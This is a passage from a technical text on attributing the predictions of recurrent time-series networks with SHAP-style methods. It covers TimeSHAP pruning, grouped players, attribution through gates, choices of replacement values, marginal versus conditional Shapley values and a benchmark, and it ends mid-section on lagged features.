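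Altering the whole sequence gives each event a score without requiring access to the hidden state, so it suits bidirectional networks, which also read the window from end to start and have no single hidden state that contains the past. However, the network has to process the entire sequence for every coalition, and the number of players grows with the length of the sequence. The scores also do not explain how an early event affected the output. The network may have stored the event, or the event may have changed a gate that let in something else.

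### TimeSHAP's three kinds of score

TimeSHAP alters the whole sequence. It arranges the sequence as a matrix X with a row for each feature and a column for each event, and uses a second matrix B of the same shape for the replacement values. Removing a player means copying its part of B into X. Depending on the score it is computing, TimeSHAP builds the altered sequence X′ in one of three ways:

- For feature scores, X′ = diag(z) X + (I − diag(z)) B. The list z has one number per feature, and a zero replaces an entire row.
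- For event scores, X′ = X diag(z) + B (I − diag(z)). The list has one number per event, and a zero replaces an entire column.
- For entry scores, each entry has its own number, and a zero replaces only that entry.

Here diag(z) is a square matrix with the numbers in z along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. The three calculations divide the same total, f(X) − f(B), among different sets of players.

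Long sequences have too many events for this, so TimeSHAP first merges old ones. Its pruning algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the sequence into the newest event and all the older ones, and treat these as two players.
2. Compute the exact Shapley value of the older group, which takes only four coalitions.
3. If the size of that score is below a tolerance chosen by the user, stop and keep the older group as a single player. Otherwise, move the boundary back by one event and repeat.

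With two players, the older group's score is

φ_old = ½ [v(older) − v(∅)] + ½ [f(X) − v(recent)]

The outputs v(∅) and f(X) do not depend on the boundary, so each new boundary requires only two more network runs, and the total number of runs for pruning grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Bento and colleagues found they could prune sequences flagged as fraud to about 10% of their original length. For 200 events, this would leave 20 recent events and one merged group, or about two million coalitions instead of 10^60. TimeSHAP would still have to sample, but it would cover a much larger share of the coalitions. Pruning also reduced the variation between repeated TimeSHAP runs.

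Scoring every entry still takes a lot of computation after pruning, since 20 events with 40 features each have 800 entries. TimeSHAP therefore treats an entry as a separate player only if its event and its feature both have high scores, and merges the rest into larger groups. Three high-scoring events and four high-scoring features would give 12 separate entries. This method can miss an important entry when its feature raises the output at one event and lowers it at another, because the feature's overall score may then be too low for selection.

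### The bank fraud case

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on the GRU that detects account takeovers. Across the sequences the model flagged, the most recent event accounted for 41% of the model's score on average. In one flagged sequence, the current event contributed about 0.001 to the score, while an event four steps earlier contributed 0.48. If these attributions are faithful, an explanation limited to the current event would have missed almost everything that led to that alert.

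As validation, Bento and colleagues report that the important events and features matched what fraud analysts regard as signs of account takeover. This shows that the explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful.

TimeSHAP gave a notably high score to the client's age, and Bento and colleagues found that the model had a higher rate of false alarms among older clients. This finding is more informative because it comes from the model's behaviour rather than from anyone's expectations. It is still indirect evidence, since a model that ignored age could produce the same pattern by relying on features that correlate with it, and a difference in error rates doesn't show which timesteps mattered.

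### What pruning can hide

TimeSHAP computes a score for the older timesteps as a group before merging them, so one influential early event will normally prevent the merger and make the calculation longer. This partly answers the objection by Nayebi and colleagues that TimeSHAP assumes the earliest timesteps are the least important, which is wrong for a sequence whose anomaly occurs early. The more serious problem is that the contributions of the timesteps in the group can cancel out, leaving the group's score close to zero.

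Suppose the recurrence above receives the inputs 8, −4 and 1, and zeros replace any removed inputs. The inputs contribute 2, −2 and 1, and the output is 1. TimeSHAP first separates the last input from the other two, whose combined score is zero. It stops there and reports the first two inputs as a single unimportant group. Moving the boundary back one more step would have shown that the first input alone scores 2.

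Removing both inputs leaves the output unchanged, because the hidden state after the second input is 0.5 × 8 − 4 = 0, just as if the network had read nothing. In that sense the group is unimportant, and Nayebi and colleagues describe the low combined score of neighbouring timesteps that cancel out as showing their true insignificance. But removing only the first input would lower the output from 1 to −1, and removing only the second would raise it to 3. A customer who asks whether a password reset triggered an alert wants to know the effect of that one event, which the merged score doesn't show.

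Cancellation can also occur within the formula for φ_old. A history of many small payments might raise the fraud score by 0.3 when the recent events are replaced, because such payments look odd by themselves, but lower it by 0.3 when the recent events are present, because the history makes a new payment look routine. The two halves of the formula then cancel, and TimeSHAP prunes the history even though the prediction would be 0.3 higher without it. Users can detect this by checking f(X) − v(recent), which the algorithm has already computed. To detect opposing events like those in the three-step example, they can continue through the remaining boundaries instead of stopping at the first low φ_old.

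### Choosing larger players

Merging entries before the calculation can give a different result from adding up their scores afterwards. For example, a network might sound an alarm only if a pump's pressure is high at nine successive timesteps and a valve is open at the last one. All ten entries are necessary, so each gets a tenth of the credit, and the pressure readings together get 90%. If the pressure series and the valve series are the only two players, each gets 50%. Both results are correct Shapley values, but the first calculation divides the credit equally among ten entries and the second divides it equally between two series.

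Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025), in *ShaTS*, argue for grouping entries before calculating Shapley values. Earlier work on industrial sensors had mostly scored each entry and then summed the scores for each sensor. ShaTS lets the user define a player as all readings at one instant, one feature over the whole window, or a set of related features over the whole window. They tested it on a stacked bidirectional LSTM that detects cyberattacks on a small water-treatment plant from windows of ten one-second readings. The plant's 44 active sensors and actuators become 69 columns, because a device with several states, such as a valve, needs a column for each state. Each window therefore has 690 entries but only ten instants. Treating each instant as a player gives 1,024 coalitions, so an exact explanation with the 500 background windows they used would take 512,000 network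 runs. Treating each of the 44 devices as a player would require too many network runs for an exact explanation, so for larger numbers of players ShaTS can sample coalitions of each size separately.

Grouping by device also avoids contradictory device states. When the columns for a valve's states are separate players, a coalition can represent the valve as both open and closed. ShaTS takes all the replacement values for a group from the same background window, so the valve is always in a state that really occurred.

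WindowSHAP merges neighbouring timesteps. Each player is one feature over one segment of the series, and there are three ways to define the segments:

- The stationary version cuts every feature into segments of equal length. With 20-hour segments, the brain-injury model has 372 players instead of 7,440.
- The sliding version moves a segment along the series. At each position, it divides every feature into the part inside the segment and the part outside, which gives two players per feature. A timestep's score is an average over the positions that include it, so the final scores need not add up to the prediction minus the reference output.
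- The dynamic version starts with each feature's whole series as one segment. It halves any segment whose score exceeds a threshold, until none does or the number of segments reaches a maximum.

Merging ten neighbouring timesteps into a segment reduced the computing time for the brain-injury model by 80% compared with KernelSHAP. The stationary version then divides each segment's score equally among its timesteps, so a flat stretch in the chart reflects the method rather than the network.

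The dynamic version can miss timesteps whose effects cancel out anywhere in the series, not only in the distant past, because the score of a segment with opposing halves may never exceed the threshold. The published algorithm also compares the threshold with the signed score, so it would not split a segment that strongly lowers the output. Nayebi and colleagues preferred the dynamic version's explanation of a mortality prediction to KernelSHAP's because it concentrated on the last timesteps, which they considered more realistic, but this is again a judgement about plausibility.

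SequenceSHAP (published as SeqSHAP by Jiang and colleagues in 2024) also divides the series into subsequences, but uses the same borders for every feature. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, consider this too restrictive when only some features change together. In their method, each player is a group of features over one time segment, and each group has its own segment borders. The method groups features by their statistical dependence in the training data, including non-linear dependence. Within the window being explained, it then places borders where the distribution of a group's values changes by more than chance would produce. For a bidirectional LSTM that classified heart recordings with 12 channels and 1,000 timesteps, this reduced 12,000 entries to about 32 players on average.

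As with LIME's data-driven segments, these groups and borders may not match what the network uses. In share-price data, the method grouped each day's opening, lowest and closing prices but left the highest price alone. A coalition could then keep those three prices and replace the highest with an average, which can be below the day's lowest price. Kim and Park warn that their groups reflect dependence between features, not causation.

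*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a method for series with a single feature, trains a separate model to find short shapes that help distinguish the classes. The players are the segments of the series that match those shapes. To save time, it scores each segment using only coalitions of segments that are directly or indirectly connected to it. The results are therefore not ordinary Shapley values and are not guaranteed to have local accuracy.

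For a window of 50 timesteps with ten features, the choices compare as follows:

| Method | What one player contains | Number of players |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP on entries | One feature at one timestep | 500 |
| TimeSHAP, event scores | All features at one timestep | 50 before pruning |
| TimeSHAP, feature scores | One feature at all timesteps | 10 before pruning |
| WindowSHAP, stationary | One feature over one segment | 100 with five-step segments |
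| SequenceSHAP | A subsequence with the same borders for every feature | Depends on the borders |
| ShaTS | One timestep, one feature, or a set of related features | 50, 10 or fewer |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | A group of features over that group's own segment | Depends on the data |

### DeepSHAP and the gates

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with KernelSHAP, avoids coalitions by using the network's internal values. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity for the real input with its activity for a reference input. DeepSHAP runs the network on both and assigns a multiplier to each component, equal to the component's contribution to the change in output divided by the change in its own input. For a squashing function σ whose input moves from a₀ to a, the multiplier is

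m = [σ(a) − σ(a₀)] / (a − a₀)

The method then works backwards from the output, multiplying the multipliers along each path and adding the products for all paths that lead to the same entry. In a recurrent network, the paths from an early entry run through all the later hidden states. The entry's score is its total multiplier times the difference between its real value and its reference value. A single backward pass scores every entry in the window, whether there are 50 or 7,440. The user may repeat the pass for several reference windows and average the results.

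This chain of multipliers only approximates the Shapley values of the whole network. Lundberg and Lee derive exact values for individual components that are linear, select a maximum, or apply an activation function to one input. A gate is none of these, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that DeepLIFT's developers did not design it for multiplicative connections, and call its extension to recurrent networks an open question.

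If a gate moves from 0.1 to 0.9 while its signal moves from 0 to 2, their product rises from 0 to 1.8. Changing the gate alone leaves the product at 0, and changing the signal alone raises it to 0.2. The remaining 1.6 appears only when both change, so any attribution rule needs a way to divide it between them.

| Rule | Credit to the gate | Credit to the signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the product | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
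| Gradient times change | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| All to the signal | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| In proportion to their values | 0.56 | 1.24 | 1.8 |
| Equal halves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The gradient rule counts the shared part twice, so its total is nearly double the real change. Arras and colleagues consider an earlier comparison of explanation methods inconclusive for recurrent networks because it used this rule to pass credit through gates. Users can detect the error by checking whether the scores add up to the prediction minus the reference output. The other four rules all give the correct total, so users cannot distinguish between them with this check.

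The way a product's credit is divided between the signal and the gate affects how much credit earlier timesteps receive. In an LSTM, the forget gate fₜ multiplies the old cell state cₜ₋₁, which is the signal, and so controls how much of its memory the network keeps. If the signal gets all the credit, that credit flows back to earlier timesteps. The Shapley rule gives part of the credit to the gate, and some of that part reaches the current input because the gate depends partly on it. Two programs called DeepSHAP could therefore rank the timesteps differently if they handle products differently.

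Poerner and colleagues combined DeepLIFT's rule for squashing functions with the rule that gives all the credit for a product to the signal and none to the gate. Arras and colleagues report that this workaround performed well, on a par with layer-wise relevance propagation, another backward method that used the same rule for products. But it no longer approximates Shapley values at the gates, because a gate that changes the output should receive some credit.

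The exact Shapley value of each product would not fully solve the problem either, because calculating it includes a case in which the gate has changed but the signal has not. An LSTM computes the input gate and its signal, the new content, from the same current input and previous hidden state, so there may be no input window that produces this combination.

### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP, also known as expected gradients, can pass through gates without a special rule. It draws a reference window x′ from the background set and a random number α between 0 and 1, and computes the gradient at a point on the straight line from x′ to the real window x. The score of entry i is the average over many draws:

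φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the gradients account for the entire change in output from x′ to x. With enough draws, the scores therefore add up to the prediction minus the average output on the background set. If the gate and signal in the example above both change along straight lines, their credits equal their Shapley values, 0.8 and 1.0. The method also works when a squashing function has levelled off at the real input, because the line from x′ to x usually passes through the function's steeper part.

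GradientSHAP does not, in general, estimate the Shapley values defined by coalitions. Suppose an early input x controls both the input gate and the new content of an LSTM, and a later input y controls the output gate, so that the output behaves like x²y. Both inputs are 1 and both references are 0. Neither input has an effect alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. GradientSHAP gives x a score of 2/3 and y a score of 1/3, because x enters the product twice. An input that acts through several gates can therefore receive more credit from GradientSHAP than from KernelSHAP.

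The intermediate windows can also be unrealistic. A blend of two temperature series is still fairly smooth, but a point halfway between two categories, such as an open and a closed valve, has no meaning. Arras and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients, which follows the same kind of line from a single reference, did worse than methods adapted to LSTMs in two earlier comparisons.

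## What should stand in for a timestep that has been removed?

A recurrent network needs a value for every feature at every timestep, so LIME and SHAP have to replace whatever they remove. The replacement determines what the scores measure, and an unrealistic one can make the network behave in ways it never does on real data. Researchers disagree about whether replacements should be consistent with the remaining inputs. Consistent replacements are better for finding which inputs carry useful information, but replacements chosen without regard to the remaining inputs are better for finding which ones the network uses.

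### Why a step cannot be left out

A recurrent network needs a value for every feature at each step, because it multiplies the input by a matrix of fixed size. It can process a shorter sequence, so a whole step can be removed, but this moves every earlier input one step closer to the end. For example, the recurrence hₜ = 0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ returns 3 for the inputs 4, 2 and 1. Without the second input, it returns 0.5 × 4 + 1, which is also 3. The second input seems to have had no effect, but only because removing it doubled the first input's contribution from 1 to 2. Replacing the second input with zero preserves the timing, and the output falls to 2.

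Replacing a removed timestep with zeros still gives the network an input. In raw weather data, zero means a dry day for rainfall and a frost for temperature. In standardised data, where each feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it means an average day. The gates also still operate when the input is zero, so the network keeps updating its memory.

Replacing removed timesteps with the training mean avoids midsummer frosts but can be just as unrealistic. If it rains 10 mm on one day in five, the mean is 2 mm a day, so a stretch of removed days becomes a stretch with 2 mm of rain every day instead of mostly dry days with occasional heavier rain.

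KernelSHAP usually takes its replacements from a background set. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write its estimate as

v(S) ≈ (1/K) Σ f(x_S, x⁽ᵏ⁾_R)

Here x_S contains the inputs that stay, R is the set of removed inputs, and x⁽ᵏ⁾_R contains their values in the k-th of K background windows. All the replacements in one altered window come from the same real window, so they are consistent with one another, though they may be inconsistent with the inputs that stay. LIME's default sampler draws each column separately, so its replacements are not even consistent with one another.

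Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, build replacements from neighbouring timesteps instead. They give the example of a trading model that recommends selling just after a price peak, which it can recognise only from three consecutive prices. Treating each price as a separate feature loses this context, and they suggest that this may explain why model-agnostic methods had done poorly on recurrent networks in earlier tests. Their own method is neither LIME nor SHAP, but either could use its replacements. One of these is the moving average

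μₜ = (xₜ₋w + … + xₜ + … + xₜ₊w) / (2w + 1)

A moving average that replaces a timestep includes the removed value, so with w = 1 (one neighbour on each side) a third of that value stays in the input. In a smooth series, the neighbours also contain most of the removed information, and an important day can get a low score because its replacement is almost identical to the original value.

The remaining option is to train a generative model to fill the gap with values that are likely given the rest of the window. The table shows how each option replaces a July temperature that LIME or SHAP has removed.

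| Replacement | What the network reads instead | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, in raw data | 0 °C | A frost in midsummer |
| Training mean | The average for the whole year | Too cold for July, and the same for every removed day |
| Background window | The temperature from another window, perhaps in January | May clash with the days around it |
| Moving average | Nearly the real temperature | Retains much of what it is meant to remove |
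| Generated value | A plausible July temperature | Depends on a second model, which may be wrong |

### How one replacement affects every later step

Suppose the recurrence above receives daily temperatures that always lay between 16 and 24 °C in training. Its hidden state settles at about twice the temperature, so the states in training lie between 32 and 48. In a window with a steady 20 °C, the state is 40. If SHAP replaces one day with zero, the state drops to 20 and then climbs to 30, 35 and 37.5 over the next three days, even though the inputs are real temperatures again. The states 20 and 30 are below the range that occurred in training.

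This recurrence is linear, so it behaves normally at 20 or 30. An LSTM, however, computes its gates from the hidden state, and training has not constrained what those gates do in such a region. If the forget gate closes, the network loses what it has stored over the previous months, and no later measurement can restore it. A milder disturbance can also last a long time if the forget gate stays close to 1.

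No one seems to have measured this drift directly, but users can do so by recording the hidden states that real windows produce and counting the states from altered windows that lie far from every recorded state.

*Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models* (Meng, 2024) provides indirect evidence from recurrent classifiers. Their accuracy stayed higher when values from a generative model replaced some of the inputs than when zeros or random noise did. Meng attributes this to the generated inputs being closer to the training data. However, a good generator could also partly restore the missing information by inferring it from the remaining inputs, which would give it an advantage over zeros even if the network had no trouble handling zeros.

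### One product, several correct answers

Even when every replacement is realistic, the scores depend on which one the user picks. Gates multiply signals, and the simplest model that multiplies two signals is f = x₁ × x₂, which outputs 6 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3.

| Inputs kept | Output with zeros as replacements | Output with ones as replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 2 |
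| x₂ only | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |

Both pairs of scores are correct, but they compare the output with different baselines. With zeros as replacements, the scores account for the difference between outputs of 6 and 0. Restoring either input alone leaves the output at zero, so the two inputs share the credit equally. With ones, the scores account for the difference between 6 and 1, so they add up to 5. The larger input gets more credit because it is further from its replacement.

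Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that this equal split occurs whenever a model multiplies independent features centred on zero, however large or small their values. Inputs of 60 and 0.1 would also get 3 each. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values give little information about models that are not sums. The result is a reason for caution with standardised data, where zero is the usual replacement, although it does not apply exactly to an LSTM, whose gates are usually partly open when their input is zero.

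Using a background set also requires choosing whether to average the network's outputs or the replacement values. Suppose the set contains two windows, (0, 0) and (2, 2). Their products are 0 and 4, so the average output is 2. The average window is (1, 1), whose output is 1. Averaging the outputs gives Shapley values of 1.5 and 2.5, while using the average window gives 2 and 3.

The average output may also be a poor reference for the reader. Kumar and colleagues point out that the scores explain why the model made this prediction rather than the average one, which may never occur. A fraud detector that returns either 0.01 or 0.99 might average 0.05, a score it never returns.

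### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Marginal Shapley values, whose replacements ignore the remaining inputs, and conditional ones, whose replacements depend on them, differ only in the value of a coalition:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

E denotes an average over the data, and X_R contains the removed inputs' values in those data. The condition after the vertical bar restricts the average to cases that match the remaining inputs. Other authors call marginal values "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold".

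Suppose a network reads only the later of two timesteps, so f = x₂. Both timesteps are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and both have the value 1 in the input being explained. If x₂ is removed and x₁ is kept, the marginal average of x₂ is 0. Its conditional average is 0.9, because a value of 1 at the first timestep makes a similar value likely at the second.

| Steps kept | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
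|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Latest only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of the earlier and latest steps | 0 and 1 | 0.45 and 0.55 |

The conditional score of the earlier step is ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45. The network's output does not depend on that step, yet the step gets almost half the credit. As the correlation approaches 1, the split approaches equal halves. In a window of 180 nearly identical steps, each would get about 1/180 of the credit, regardless of which steps the output depended on.

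Conditional scores can mislead anyone who wants to know how far back a network's memory reaches. With weather data, for example, distant timesteps may receive nonzero scores only because the weather changes slowly and they resemble the recent timesteps that the network uses.

The original SHAP paper defined its values conditionally, but KernelSHAP estimates them as if the features were independent, so it returns marginal values. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether this is a flaw or an unintended benefit. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between conditional and marginal values a source of controversy.

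### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP is right to use marginal values, even though they were meant only to approximate conditional ones. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as the temperature on day 40, from the number entered into the model. Changing the real temperature might change the weather for the rest of the week, but changing the number leaves the other inputs as they are, and only the number can affect the output. An explanation of the model should therefore set some inputs and let the others vary as they normally do, which is what marginal values do. This requires no theory of how temperature affects rainfall. They conclude that it is a mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating conditional values more accurately.

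They also compared the two kinds of score on linear models and found that marginal scores were closer to the true contributions. But like the loan test by Chen and colleagues, this test favours marginal scores, because its definition of a true contribution is the same as the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

Conditional values are also hard to compute, because the exact calculation needs a distribution for every coalition and the data rarely contain enough cases to estimate these distributions. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data. In an extreme case, temperatures are recorded to so many decimal places that no other training window has exactly the same value on day 40. Restricting the average to matching windows then leaves only the window being explained, so any single entry seems to determine the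 prediction, and all 900 entries get the same score. Practical methods avoid this by assuming a distribution or giving weight to near matches, but the scores then depend on that choice. Even with a linear model and an assumed normal distribution, Chen and colleagues needed six hours of computing to prepare conditional values for their data on 1,000 genes.

### The case for conditional values

Aas and colleagues take v(S) to mean the prediction one would expect when only the inputs in S are known. The conditional average is then the best guess, as measured by squared error. By this standard, assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. Janzing and colleagues would reply that the standard concerns what someone could infer from the inputs, not what the model does with them.

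A stronger objection is that marginal values rely on the model's behaviour on inputs it was never trained to handle. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much this matters for an isolation forest, a model that detects outliers. Each artificial data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The detector classified every point correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest scores. Marginal explanations failed to do this for about a quarter of outliers at very low noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The marginal replacements had mixed readings of 0 with readings of 1, which created new outliers. Conditional explanations failed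 far less often.

The model in this experiment was not recurrent, but its features resemble successive measurements of a slowly changing quantity, so the same problem may arise with time series. The marginal scores may not have misdescribed the detector, since they averaged its real outputs on mixed inputs. However, those outputs did little to explain why the original point was unusual.

Frye and colleagues also show that marginal scores can conceal a model's reliance on sensitive information. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the two networks' conditional scores were similar. Zero is faithful as a measure of whether the network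 reads the entry for sex, but an auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still depend on information about sex needs the conditional score.

Conditional values also have a weakness, because they are the same for any two models that agree on all realistic data. If rainfall and river level always move together, conditional values cannot distinguish a network that uses rainfall directly from one that infers it from the river level. Frye and colleagues prove that, for a model that predicts perfectly, conditional values depend only on how well the features predict the outcome, so they describe the data rather than the particular model.

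Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal values a catch-22, because conditional values require another model of how all the features are related, while marginal values require inputs that break those relations. Engineered features make such breaks unavoidable. For example, if a flood model reads both daily rainfall and its three-day total, replacing one day's rainfall makes the total wrong. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's unrealistic samples, which made the models' explanations look fair.

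Chen and colleagues, whose loan and gene examples favoured different kinds of value, recommend marginal values when the goal is to explain the model itself. Testing whether scores are faithful to a recurrent network has the same goal. Marginal values are the better starting point because they give no credit to an entry the network does not use. They can still give misleading credit to entries it does use, if the network's behaviour on the altered windows has no bearing on its behaviour on the real window.

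The two kinds of value are identical when the players are independent, so the dispute disappears in that case. Grouping days into longer segments can make the players closer to independent. If the correlation between days is multiplied by 0.9 for each day of separation, neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.9, but days ten apart have a correlation of only 0.35. Removing ten-day segments therefore creates fewer clashes than removing single days.

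### Learning the replacements

Frye and colleagues developed two ways to estimate conditional values when the data are too complex for a formula. One is to train a variational autoencoder, a generative model, to produce likely values for any set of missing inputs. The same generator can be reused for many models trained on the same data.

The other skips the replacements. It trains a second network g to predict the first network's output from incomplete inputs, by minimising the average of

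[f(x) − g(x_S)]²

over many data points and coalitions. The best possible g equals the conditional v(S). In a survey on drug use with ten yes-or-no features, Frye and colleagues could work out the smallest achievable error, 0.0436. The second network reached 0.0441, the generator 0.0536, and marginal replacements 0.0634. The second network also needed about a tenth as many model runs as the generator, but users have to train a new one for every model they want to explain.

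With this approach, the original network processes only real inputs, so replacements could not make a recurrent network's hidden state drift. The scores would come from g, so any error in g's approximation of the original network would affect them.

### A benchmark with exact answers

Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, tested how much these choices matter for time-varying data by comparing ten ways of computing Shapley values on five artificial datasets and three real ones. For the artificial data they trained a small feedforward network on segment averages, a convolutional network and a transformer, and for the real data they used convolutional or transformer-based models. None of these was a standard recurrent network, so the results show how well replacement methods estimate Shapley values but not how a hidden state reacts to the replacements.

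The artificial sequences imitate the movements of 5 or 17 body joints over 16 or 20 frames, and the models sort them into three classes by the average position of the first joint. The players in the Shapley calculation are segments of time, whole joints, or single joints within one segment. Because Papillon and colleagues chose the distribution of the data, they could calculate the exact average of any removed inputs, either given the remaining inputs or ignoring them. They put these averages into the trained model for every coalition, or for a large sample of coalitions when there were more than 12 players. This gave exact Shapley values when the players were time segments.

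These values are exact for one definition, in which the benchmark runs the model once on the average replacement. Averaging the model's outputs over many replacements can give a different result, as the product example shows. A low error also shows only that a method has estimated its target accurately, not that the target is a faithful account of the model.

Papillon and colleagues score each method against its own target, marginal or conditional, which they call game-matched grading. Earlier benchmarks had compared every method with the conditional values. The error is 1 minus the correlation between estimated and exact scores, so 0 is perfect. The artificial data are centred on zero, which makes zero the exact marginal replacement. On the simplest dataset, with time segments as players, zeros had an error of 0.00 against the marginal target and 0.25 against the conditional one. The 0.25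 reflects only the difference between the two targets. On periodic data with connected joints, with single joints in one segment as players, background sampling had an error of 0.14 against the marginal target and 0.71 against the conditional one. On a dataset whose joints moved independently, with whole joints as players, the two targets were the same.

### When learned replacements helped

The table shows the errors for time segments, the players most relevant to recurrent networks. Each method is scored against its own target.

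| Replacement | Target | Three non-periodic datasets | Two periodic datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background samples | Marginal | 0.28 to 0.41 | 0.16 and 0.21 |
| Variational autoencoder | Conditional | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.76 and 0.87 |
| Flow-matching generator | Conditional | 0.29 to 0.41 | 0.77 and 0.78 |
| Fitted normal distribution | Conditional | 0.23 to 0.28 | 0.61 and 0.69 |
| Draws from the true distribution | Conditional | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.22 and 0.22 |

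On non-periodic data, the variational autoencoder did best, while the other generator did no better than background samples. Papillon and colleagues conclude that generated replacements help only when the generator has learned the data well.

Part of the autoencoder's lead comes from how the benchmark handles randomness. Each random method averages five draws into one replacement, while the target uses the average of infinitely many. Background samples have an error mainly because the average of five windows is not exactly zero. The autoencoder beat draws from the true distribution, which is possible because its draws vary less, so their average is steadier. When the players were single joints in one segment, the autoencoder's advantage over background samples disappeared on two of the three non-periodic datasets.

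TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP used zeros, the exact marginal replacement, but still had errors between 0.29 and 0.71 on the non-periodic data. Each method has its own players and its own way of estimating scores. The benchmark then combined those scores into its own segments, which can change the result, as in the pump and valve example.

### Why time segments failed on periodic data

Two of the artificial datasets have movement that repeats, as in walking. Any segment reveals most of what happens in the others, so a conditional method can reconstruct a removed segment almost perfectly and the prediction barely changes. The exact conditional scores are nearly equal across segments, just as 180 nearly identical timesteps would each get 1/180 of the credit. The scores varied only about a third to a half as much as on the other datasets, so small errors in a generator obscured the differences between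 segments.

Papillon and colleagues call time segments meaningless as players for periodic data. This holds for conditional values, but the exact marginal scores kept their full spread, and estimates from background samples had errors of only 0.16 and 0.21. Marginal scores could therefore be informative, and conditional scores flat, for a recurrent network that reads one part of a daily or yearly cycle. With whole joints as players, the autoencoder's error on periodic data with connected joints fell from 0.87 to 0.22.

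### What happened on real data

The real datasets contain the movements of people with Parkinson's disease, electrocardiograms, and recordings of everyday sounds. Papillon and colleagues had no exact scores for these datasets, so they used two measures based on removing players. The first is the correlation, over many coalitions, between the removed players' total score and the drop in the model's confidence. The second removes players in order from highest score to lowest and averages the drop.

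The best method often depended on the measure. For the movement data with time segments as players, background samples gave the highest correlations, 0.96 and 0.95 for the two models. Replacing segments with the mean gave the largest average drops, 0.29 and 0.35, compared with 0.12 and 0.16 for background samples. When the players were single joints in one segment, replacing them with zeros gave the highest correlation for one model, 0.89, but an average drop of −0.11, meaning that the model became more confident on average when the players ranked most important were removed first. For the sound recordings divided into time segments, background samples did best on both measures.

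Each method is tested with its own replacements, so the results are hard to compare. A replacement that disturbs the model more can produce a larger drop in the model's score even when the method ranks the timesteps no better.

Papillon and colleagues recommend checking a generator before using it for explanations. The user hides one player, generates it from the rest, and correlates the result with the real values. The correlation should be higher than the user could get by copying the most similar visible player or by generating the whole sequence without seeing any of it. For the movement data, the generators reached correlations of 0.96 to 1.00, but generating the sequence with no visible players reached 0.99 because people's gaits are so alike. The check therefore could not show that the generators were using the visible inputs.

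The result was clearer for electrocardiograms, which have 12 leads recording the same heartbeat from different positions. The generators reconstructed a missing lead with correlations of 0.95 and 0.96, but the correlations fell to 0.05 and 0.10 when a segment was missing from all the leads. Even so, the autoencoder that failed this check had the largest average drop for time segments, 0.59, while no other method exceeded 0.27.

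Removing a whole timestep from a recurrent network's input leaves no measurement from that moment, as does removing a segment from all 12 leads of an ECG. A weather generator might pass the check for temperature, which neighbouring days largely determine, but fail it for rainfall. If a generator fails the check, Papillon and colleagues advise using a standard replacement and interpreting the scores as marginal.

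## How is credit given to lagged features?

In time-series work, "lag" can mean a reading's position in the window, a column that copies an earlier value, or an effect that takes several steps to appear. Each causes a different problem for LIME and SHAP. Several methods deal with lag by adding timesteps in chronological order, but this assumes which timestep deserves the credit when two act together.

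### Three meanings of lag

Suppose a network reads 50 days of rainfall and forecasts the level of a river.

- Rain that fell three days before the end of the window has a lag of 3. Every entry has a lag in this sense, and it is what LIME's column names, such as "rain_t-3", refer to.
- An engineer may add a column to each day's data that repeats the rainfall of the day before. This is a lagged feature, and its values are copies.
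- Rain in the hills may take three days to reach the gauge. The network then has to keep a reading in its hidden state until the reading matters, so the effect is delayed even if the data contain no lagged columns.

Models without a memory need lagged columns because they get a single row of data for each prediction, and each reading appears only once in that row. A recurrent network reads many rows in succession, so lagged columns repeat the same readings across rows. If an engineer adds columns for the rainfall one, two and three days earlier, a 50-day window has 200 rainfall entries but only 53 different readings. Forty-seven of those readings appear four times, while the newest appears once.

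### One reading in several entries

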